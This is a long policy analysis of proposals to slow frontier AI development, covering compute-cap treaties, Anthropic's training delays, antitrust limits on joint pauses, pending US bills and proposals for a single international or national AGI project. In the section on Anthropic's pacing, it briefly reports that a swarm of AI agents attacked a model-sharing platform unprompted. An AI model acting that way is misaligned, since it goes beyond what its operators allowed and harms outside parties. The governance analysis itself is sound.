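An earlier draft treaty, which the campaigner Andrea Miotti helped to write, also sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But it would ban possessing and using models above the limit as well as developing them, for civilians and militaries alike. Developers of models between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following safety rules. Countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit. The treaty would take effect 60 days after any two countries had ratified it, whereas MIRI's plan begins with the two leading powers.

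Aguirre sets his limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP for training. He adds a limit on running models of 10²⁰ operations a second, about the peak output of 100,000 H100s. The American government would first ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the training limit, and would warn other countries that it might lift the pause if they didn't follow. Later, the chips would help to enforce the limits. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing, much as a phone maker can lock a stolen phone from a distance.

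How much difference these limits would make depends on how many models already exceed them. The most useful counts come from Scher and colleagues, Epoch AI's list of very large models, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). For the highest limit, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) collects forecasts of when someone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

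| Training compute | Rule above this level | Models already above it | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI's treaty: approval and monitoring | At least 324 above 10²³ alone, May 2025 | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's treaty: no training. Miotti's draft: no training, possession or use | 50 to 100, mid-2025 | Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Aguirre: registration of training runs | 33, around mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
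| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre: no training or use | None known, September 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative |

All these figures are too low for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's list covers only models that developers have announced, and it doesn't count later versions of the same model separately. It names another 22 models that might be above 10²⁵ FLOP. Only two models on the list had an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, or 10 in its slower scenario and 80 in its faster one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Aguirre's limit may now be within reach too, if Greenblatt's guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos is right.

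### Caps below and above the frontier

Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute to train as MIRI's treaty would allow. A cap that low would end the race to larger training runs. No company could gain by being the first to train a larger model, because each would be limited to new models far smaller than those it already had.

Such a cap would also preserve the lead of whoever had the best model when the treaty took effect, since they could keep running it and a newcomer could not legally train its equal. The leading companies might welcome that, but the country in second place would probably like it less. The cap also gives developers a reason to finish their largest training runs before the treaty takes effect, so serious negotiations could speed up the race. Miotti's draft would remove this incentive, since nobody could keep a model above the limit. But governments would then have to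 withdraw models that people have already downloaded, which Scher and colleagues consider infeasible.

If a cap on training compute is set above what frontier models use now, developers still have the room and the incentive to race until they reach it. Aguirre's proposed limit is about twice the training compute of Grok 4. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will double in about five months.

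A cap does make being first less valuable, though. A company that gets ahead may otherwise use its lead to get further ahead, but under a cap it has to stop at the limit while its rivals catch up, so it gains only the extra business it can do in the meantime. A high cap therefore weakens the incentive to race without removing it, which may be enough if the worst dangers lie above the cap. Nobody knows whether they do, and partly for that reason Scher and colleagues chose a low limit, accepting that it would forbid some harmless training.

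Aguirre agrees that a compute limit would probably not prevent dangerous AGI unless it was quite low. His cap is mainly a barrier to superintelligence, and he wants other rules to slow developers before they reach it. He grades systems by autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (matching experts at those tasks). If a developer planned a system that was strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve its safety plan before training. The developer would also be liable for harm even if nobody could show that it had been careless. Weaker or more specialised systems would face lighter rules, which gives companies a reason to compete over those instead.

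### What a compute cap misses

A company can get more out of a model after training it by letting it reason for longer about each problem or by running thousands of copies at once. Both are forms of inference, the running of a trained model, which doesn't count as training compute. Aguirre's limit on operations per second would restrict inference, though a company could try to get round the limit by presenting one large system as several separate ones.

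MIRI's treaty largely allows existing models to keep running. Scher and colleagues explained that, as of August 2025, running existing models didn't obviously seem to contribute much to creating superintelligence. It is also much easier to check that a chip isn't training a new model than to check what an old model is working on. But they warned that if governments waited until models could do a substantial share of AI research, a treaty would have to control running models too. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a government adopting the treaty today could rely much less on the August 2025 judgement.

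MIRI's treaty and Aguirre's accounting both include the later stages of training, so they avoid the problem Kaplan sees in limiting only the first stage. The treaty may still have a loophole, because its limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training applies to each run. A developer might try to add almost 10²⁴ FLOP in total through eleven successive runs of 9 × 10²². But each run would need approval from both inspectors, who would presumably notice the pattern. To avoid inspection, the developer would have to keep every run below 10²² FLOP, and would then need about a hundred runs to add as much.

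Better methods are the hardest problem for a compute cap, because a developer that can't use more compute has a stronger reason to get more from the compute it has. Aguirre expects this and counts it as a benefit, because companies would put their resources into making smaller systems better and more specialised. That might well benefit customers, but rivals rushing to find the best method would still be racing, and they may still skip tests to get there first. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggests how much room a cap at that level would have left for such a race.

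One way to keep a compute cap effective as methods improve is to lower it, through the yearly reviews in Miotti's draft or through the international agency that Aguirre proposes. This leaves research unrestricted, but reviewers would always be reacting to progress that had already happened, and as the cap fell they would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. The other way is MIRI's proposed ban on some research, which aims to stop the progress itself. The ban would restrict work in laboratories and universities, and officials would have to decide which ideas are too useful to pursue. It is the only one of these measures that deals directly with competition over methods. Without it, or a cap that falls quickly enough, a limit on compute alone would mostly shift the race from compute to methods.

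### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for a cap below the existing level, since it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of these ships, which it listed by name. As intended, the five navies built hardly any new battleships for about a decade.

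The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a navy could build. Competition shifted to cruisers, and the naval powers were soon building them up to the permitted size. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on a limit to their number in 1927. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted one in the London treaty of 1930, but Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936.

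Nuclear testing followed the same pattern. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground. In 1974 they agreed to limit those explosions to 150 kilotons.

The naval comparison supports the worry that rivals move to whatever a treaty leaves out, but it probably understates the problem for AI. A cruiser was a poor substitute for a battleship, so the treaty kept the most powerful fleets smaller than they would have been, even while the cruiser race went on. Longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and better methods are much closer substitutes for a larger training run, because they can all raise the same general capability. Compliance is also harder to verify for AI, since inspectors could count battleships in a harbour and confirm that one had been scrapped, whereas a developer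 can copy a model onto a few disks.

AI is easier to limit in another respect, because training, experiments and inference all run on the same kinds of chip, while the navies would have needed a separate rule for every type of ship. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. A limit on the total number of chips would restrict all three activities at once, though it wouldn't stop developers from finding better methods. MIRI's treaty includes a version of this limit, under which the Executive Council could restrict how many AI chips the world produces each year.

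## Can competing companies in one country keep to a common limit?

MIRI's treaty would need two rival governments to agree. American AI companies already answer to the same government, so limiting them requires no diplomacy. Most of the limits Americans proposed for them in late 2026 are pace limits, not caps on model size. A company can adopt such a limit alone, several companies can agree on one, or Congress can impose one on all of them.

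### Slowing down alone

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down, though not to stop training models. He explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research.

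In September, Anthropic committed itself to one of the three steps in his plan. It would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. The other two steps were common limits among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments. Both required others to agree, so Anthropic did not yet promise to slow down.

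Anthropic made its promises about speed on 30 November. It had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted the time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. It could use the new model immediately for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, a technology newsletter. Parekh adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and that Amodei calls all these steps experiments rather than permanent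 commitments.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much the six-week delay and the 14-day wait slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run while its researchers kept working. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait for the whole period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days.

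A wait costs a company less than its full length because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose the old model lets them work at speed u and the new one at speed v. A wait of W days then sets them back by

W(1 − u/v) days.

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays progress by seven days. If it makes research only a quarter faster, the delay is less than three days. But the delay recurs with every new model, so the total can exceed 14 days. This calculation is much simpler than the forecasters' model. Even stopping capabilities research completely during each wait would add little time. The mathematician Olle Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely dangerous AI, and six 14-day waits total 84 days. Häggström writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing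 to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer nearly left him speechless.

It's also hard to tell from outside whether the company gives anything up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators inside the company could find out, which is a good reason to have them in place before anyone promises to slow down.

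Amodei hopes that rivals will copy such measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor tradeoff. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that it draws rivals into the race for superintelligence as well as the race to be responsible, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low.

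So far there is more evidence that companies agree with calls for restraint than that they act on them. Parekh reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026) that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the September essay on the day it appeared. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, but no laboratory paused. Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so none has much of a lead to give up.

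### An agreement among competitors

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed coordinated pausing, the best-known scheme for developers to stop together. Under this scheme, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops working on it and tells the others, who stop developing similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and reduce it, and work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

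The scheme cleverly makes honesty less of a disadvantage, because a company that reports a bad result stops its rivals as well as itself. But it lets companies race as before until a model fails a test, whereas a pace limit applies the whole time.

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), asked for much less than this. It said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but asked the American government only to support work on the technical and governance tools for doing so. It didn't ask for a pause, suggest a limit or call on the signatories' employers to agree on one. One of the eventual 1,386 signatories commented that pacing would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse. OpenAI replied to the petition that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab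 Employee Open Letter*).

Pachocki's proposal for common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text, is closer to an actual agreement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help, but less than other measures, because developers could game it (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). They point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. Pachocki also acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories.

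### Would a joint pause be legal?

Even if the companies wanted to stop together, American competition law might forbid it, as *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

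The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides for itself to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk under Section 1. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an example. A signed agreement to pause carries the most risk, since a court might treat it as a plain restriction of output. Felstead thinks an arrangement is easier to defend if each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would hold back another company's products. To prove that the companies had made a deal, a plaintiff would also use the features that would make a pause reliable, such as a duty to notify, inspections and penalties for leaving.

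Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead concedes that judges might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't customers. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

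Felstead discusses two ways to reduce the legal risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into how competitors may collaborate, could publish guidance on when a pause would be judged under the more flexible rule-of-reason test. This would reassure companies somewhat, but state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement policy, and private plaintiffs could still sue. A statute would be a cleaner solution. If Congress ordered developers to stop at a certain threshold, those that stopped would be obeying the law, which nobody could plausibly call a conspiracy.

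### A waiting period in law

A statute would also bind companies that would not sign an agreement. Amodei has suggested five principles for such a statute, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Three concern risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. The other two would control the pace of development.

The more concrete of these would make Anthropic's own wait compulsory. For the first 60 to 90 days, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the next generation, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor, and that successor builds another, without any human intervening or understanding the process.

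Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, or about four months, whereas Amodei wanted a year or two. Extending Gould and Bostock's results for 14 and 60 days in a straight line gives a one-year delay for a wait of about six months per model, but the relationship may not be linear for longer waits.

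Much would depend on how "significantly" is interpreted. Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, but a company could try to advance in steps that are each too small to count. The wait also leaves some reason to race, because whoever trains the better model first still gets to use it first, and can sell it to customers during the wait if the government allows its release. But the company can't immediately turn a small lead into a larger one.

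The remaining principle would stop companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. This deals with the incentive more directly, because a company could not get ahead by neglecting safety. But someone has to judge whether the gains match, and Lifland expects contested judgements to be unavoidable because so little is known about how to assess these risks. He would still rather leave them to the government than to the companies. He and his colleagues would prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, because a developer can more easily dispute whether its model is safe than how many chips it has used.

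### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had published three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would allow the government to block dangerous models and create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The regulator could do its job without building its own models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills and finds that only one deals directly with the pace of AI development.

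The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, limit how fast companies build capability. CAISI could require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, which could include compute. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft doesn't specify a pace limit, so officials would decide whether to set one and at what level.

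Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards. A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

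| Proposal | Control over release | Control over capability growth |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | Government can block a release | Wait of 60 to 90 days; thresholds that can block training |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary can block a release | Officials can set bounds on growth or on inputs |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | No pace limit |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Government can block dangerous models | No pace limit |
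| AI Kill Switch Act | None, only the ability to shut a system down | No pace limit |

The difference matters because a company can benefit from a model without releasing it. If the law controls only release, the company can keep its best model private and use it to develop the next one. A strict release rule might even encourage this, by making it harder to reach customers without restricting research. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal use as well.

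The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once to halt a model, but its main weakness is that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. It also has only one Republican sponsor so far. Stanciuc reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) that senators in September expected none of the AI bills then before them to advance, including Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

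A state may act sooner. On 7 December California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). None of the three main federal bills would override a stronger state law. This is a recent change. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

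The obstacle is more political than practical. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic rules, and thinks the government could already, with little setup time, require American companies to pace themselves. In June 2026, by Parekh's account, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. This gives the claim some support, though stopping a sale is easier than supervising research.

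### Cartels, capture and foreign rivals

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic could object that cartels also protect their members' commercial advantage. If no company may release a better product too soon, every company can earn money from its current one for longer, and the delay harms customers. Felstead shares some of this suspicion. He opposes a general exemption from antitrust law and wants a narrow mechanism, with conditions that prevent companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion. A limit set by a public body avoids the worst of the problem, because the companies never have to negotiate with each other.

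But they can try to influence the public body. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability.

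The episode is a good reason to care who writes the standards. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and many other organisations had already urged the Senate to have the government write them, not AI companies. The SAFE AI Act gives the government that job. Jacobs, one of the Act's sponsors, describes it as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

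No domestic law can fully resolve the worry about foreign rivals, but one could delay American companies by up to roughly the length of their lead without putting them behind. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A waiting period that delayed them by 3.5 to 5 months would be shorter than a lead of that size, but the extra year or two that he hopes for would exceed it unless China slowed down too. He would try to preserve the lead with tighter controls on exports to China, and he still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

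Lifland, by contrast, thinks America's lead is far too short, because making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. He would therefore pause American research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

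## How would a single sanctioned project work, and which race would it end?

Amodei and Lifland both treat America's lead over China as time that developers could spend on safety. But if a leading American company slowed down alone, its domestic rivals would overtake it long before a Chinese company did. Supporters of a single sanctioned project want to give one organisation the whole lead so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment. They disagree about who should own the project, whom to ban from competing with it and what should happen to the existing companies. Those choices determine which race the project would end.

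### A monopoly for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most complete monopoly. Member states would ban everyone but the consortium from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as the draft treaty that Miotti helped to write. Each government would order cloud-computing companies in its territory to block larger runs. The companies could do this fairly easily because they already track how much computing their customers use. Members would also withhold AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

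Existing companies could keep building specialised systems, for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection, but would have to stop developing frontier models. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the best then available and look for designs that its researchers could understand and keep within bounds. If it could prove a model safe, it would slowly move on to more capable ones. If not, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

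Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly because unsafe systems win when developers compete. A system restricted for safety does less than one with more computing power and an internet connection. They also think that testing finished models comes too late, since a model could become dangerous during training.

According to *Taking control*, another 2023 version of the proposal, a global compute cap would let MAGIC take its time by keeping the consortium from "getting locked into a dangerous race". The cap would prevent such a race even if MAGIC never opened.

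MAGIC would end the race between states as well as between companies, provided all the leading states joined. Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether such a ban is politically feasible. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans, then attract the rest with a share of the scientific and economic benefits. The laboratory could be in a neutral country such as Singapore.

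### A coalition that hires the companies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) begins with what the American government might accept. Its author, the philosopher William MacAskill, models the project on Intelsat, the consortium through which the United States and its partners built a communications satellite network from 1964. The founding members of "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder despite its chip industry, because leaving it out would make it easier for China to join as an ordinary member.

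The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise do, which would give them a reason to want the contract.

Under the plan's summary, members would ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty, however, would let a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research to a meaningful degree. The project could change the threshold as methods improved. Countries that stayed out but kept to the limit would receive cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all trade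 in AI and its products.

MacAskill wants at least a short monopoly, mainly so that the developer can slow down during an intelligence explosion. He writes that even being able to pause for a few months at a time "could be hugely valuable". A monopolist could also hold back the most dangerous uses of AI and more easily protect its models from theft.

MacAskill's plan would try to gain time by funding enormous training runs, even though they would bring AGI closer. He accepts this in order to have a developer far enough ahead to stop and start as it chooses. At the current growth rate of frontier training compute, a run three to ten times larger than usual would put the project roughly 8 to 17 months ahead of the trend, though a rival with better methods could catch up sooner. He proposes the plan tentatively, as an interim arrangement, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI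 or by 2045, whichever comes first.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a similar coalition that would grow into a near-monopoly without banning anyone. The United States, its allies and private companies would jointly order the next generation of AI chips and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster for each new generation, and chip makers would eventually sell their best chips to the partnership first, or exclusively. A company could then join, train its own smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Belfield considers outright nationalisation very unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition.

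### A project run by the American government

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Critics of the comparison include Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist. The government might not need to buy any companies, because the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government used these powers to claim most computing capacity, nobody else would have enough for a frontier training run. Lawyers disagree about whether it could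 do this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

The project would probably aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries, which would make it harder for the project's leaders to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants them to be able to abandon a fast route to AGI if they find it can't be safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to refuse new training runs. Both the technical staff and the leadership could call an emergency pause, and the project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage. Some staff would work on ways to verify an international limit, so that the leaders would have something to negotiate with if they decided not to finish. Without rules like these, a monopoly could slow down but might never do so.

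A national AI project doesn't have to be a monopoly. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by connecting supercomputers and AI systems across the department's national laboratories. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) reports that one of the mission's main architects compares its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission leaves private developers free to compete, so it doesn't end the race between them.

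Public ownership might not end the race either. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving such a dangerous technology in the hands of "oligarchs". That is an argument about who should own the companies, not how many there should be. If the government bought five companies and kept them separate, their managers could still compete for its money and approval.

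### A monopoly on pretraining only

A narrower design, the Pre-Training Project, would centralise only the first stage of training. Only one Western organisation would be allowed to increase the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in method) used in pretraining. It would also test its models for catastrophic dangers, and would do only the later training that its own research and testing required. At least half a dozen companies would adapt the models for particular uses, build products and compete for customers. The design is meant to stop Western companies from cutting corners on pretraining while keeping the monopolist out of the product market.

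This division made more sense when developers got most of their gains from pretraining. They now get much of a model's capability from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the companies could race in those later stages, as Kaplan warns they would under any limit on pretraining alone. The project would also train AI systems to do AI research for its own use. Unless a rule stopped the companies from adding the same ability to the models they received, they would compete over the capability that most worries people about a race. The Intelsat treaty's ban on automating AI research without permission could serve as that rule.

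| Design | Owner | Who may not compete | Existing companies | Race it would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states | Everyone, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Build specialised systems | Between companies, and between states if all the leading ones join |
| Intelsat for AGI | US-led coalition and outside investors | Members without approval, above 10²⁷ FLOP | Compete for the project's contracts | Between member countries and their companies |
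| Belfield's partnership | United States, allies and companies | Nobody by law, but the project gets the best chips | Join, or build smaller models | Between American and allied companies, once most have joined |
| US government project | US government | American companies, by law or for lack of chips | Work for the government or leave the frontier | Between American companies |
| Pre-Training Project | Left open | Other Western developers, in pretraining | Adapt and sell the project's models | Between Western companies, in pretraining |

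Only MAGIC depends on China's participation from the start. The Intelsat plan includes an invitation for China to join, while Belfield thinks his partnership is unlikely to include an adversary's projects.

An international project can also add a competitor. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China develop frontier AI together and share the cost of pretraining. They would have plenty of talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries. Their project would merge several efforts that are now too small to matter, and if it succeeded, the United States and China would face a new competitor.

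### Rivalry and new ideas inside one project

Merging the American companies would remove most of the race between them, but teams inside the project could still compete. That risk seems greatest where separate organisations remain. If the Intelsat project hired three companies and promised the next contract to whichever built the most capable model, the companies would have the same reason to skip tests as before. The project could avoid this by hiring only one company, or by making safety results a condition of the contract.

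Hausenloy and colleagues would prefer a single site but also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Such a network would bring back some of the rivalry. Hastings-Woodhouse's project would have a separate team for each approach to safety. The teams would meet regularly to compare results and could merge if one approach looked especially promising. Competition between these teams is probably harmless, since a team wins by making AI safer.

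A monopoly may also produce fewer ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. Slowing progress in capability is part of their aim, but if safety research slows just as much, the project gains less from its extra time. Belfield worries that a monopoly would stifle different approaches to pretraining. If one organisation trained the only frontier model in the West, every company that adapted the model would inherit its flaws, and researchers would have no independent model to compare it with.

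Losing ideas matters more if a rival abroad is still working. A worldwide monopoly can be slow without being overtaken, but a national one may use up its lead without ever choosing to pause.

### Would a merger increase America's lead?

A longer lead over China would give the United States less reason to hurry, so Forethought considers how merging all Western developers would affect that lead. Most obviously, one project could use everybody's chips. If five companies of equal size merged, they could train a model with five times as much compute as any of them could alone. At the current rate of growth, compute increases that much in about a year.

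But this gain comes only once, and several things could cancel it. A large project would probably be more bureaucratic than private companies and might innovate less. China could merge its own developers, perhaps faster and more efficiently, which would leave the gap unchanged or even narrow it. It could also try to hold the United States back, for instance by blockading Taiwan to cut off the US chip supply.

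Even a longer lead might not result in a pause. Forethought expects that a government that justified the merger by the need to beat China could find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time. This may be the most serious problem for supporters of a national monopoly, because they want one mainly for the freedom to slow down.

Forethought considers the overall effect of a single American project on the race with China unclear, but its best guess is that the race would intensify. This is a political judgement rather than a model forecast, and much depends on what China is doing now. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China isn't obviously talking or acting in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They point out that neither country has the level of secrecy and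 technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly relaxed its own restrictions on chip exports. If they are right, an American merger intended to win the race could instead start it. China could have a secret programme, but American leaders would then have to guess how far along it was.

### Stealing from one project or from several

China could also close a gap of many months within hours by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy can run the model and improve it without paying for the original training.

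A single project has some clear advantages in preventing this, because it has fewer separate security systems that could fail and a government would probably give it better protection than companies can afford. Belfield uses a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Only the top two are meant to stop determined states. At those levels, staff might work in small windowless rooms without their phones while the government checked their finances and approved their travel, and foreign researchers might be unable to work there at all. Belfield expects such rules to slow research and drive people away, so a company is unlikely to adopt them unless its competitors must do the same.

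That is a reason for common rules, which a government could impose on several companies without merging them. The Intelsat plan does include a protection that depends on having several governments in charge. If this is technically feasible, the project would encrypt each model, split the encrypted model among the founding members and require two-thirds of them to agree before anyone could decode it.

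However, a single project with the best model in the world would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. It could also end up with more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies would have had. Forethought concludes that the project's models would be harder to steal but that China would try harder to steal them, so theft could become more or less likely. The extra security would probably help more against weaker thieves than against China, because they can't respond with ten times the effort.

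A made-up example shows how these effects combine. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If the chance of theft is one in three, the expected lead is six months. Now suppose a merger adds three months to the lead but raises the chance of theft to one in two. The expected lead is still six months. If China also merged its developers and won back the three months, the expected lead would fall to four and a half months.

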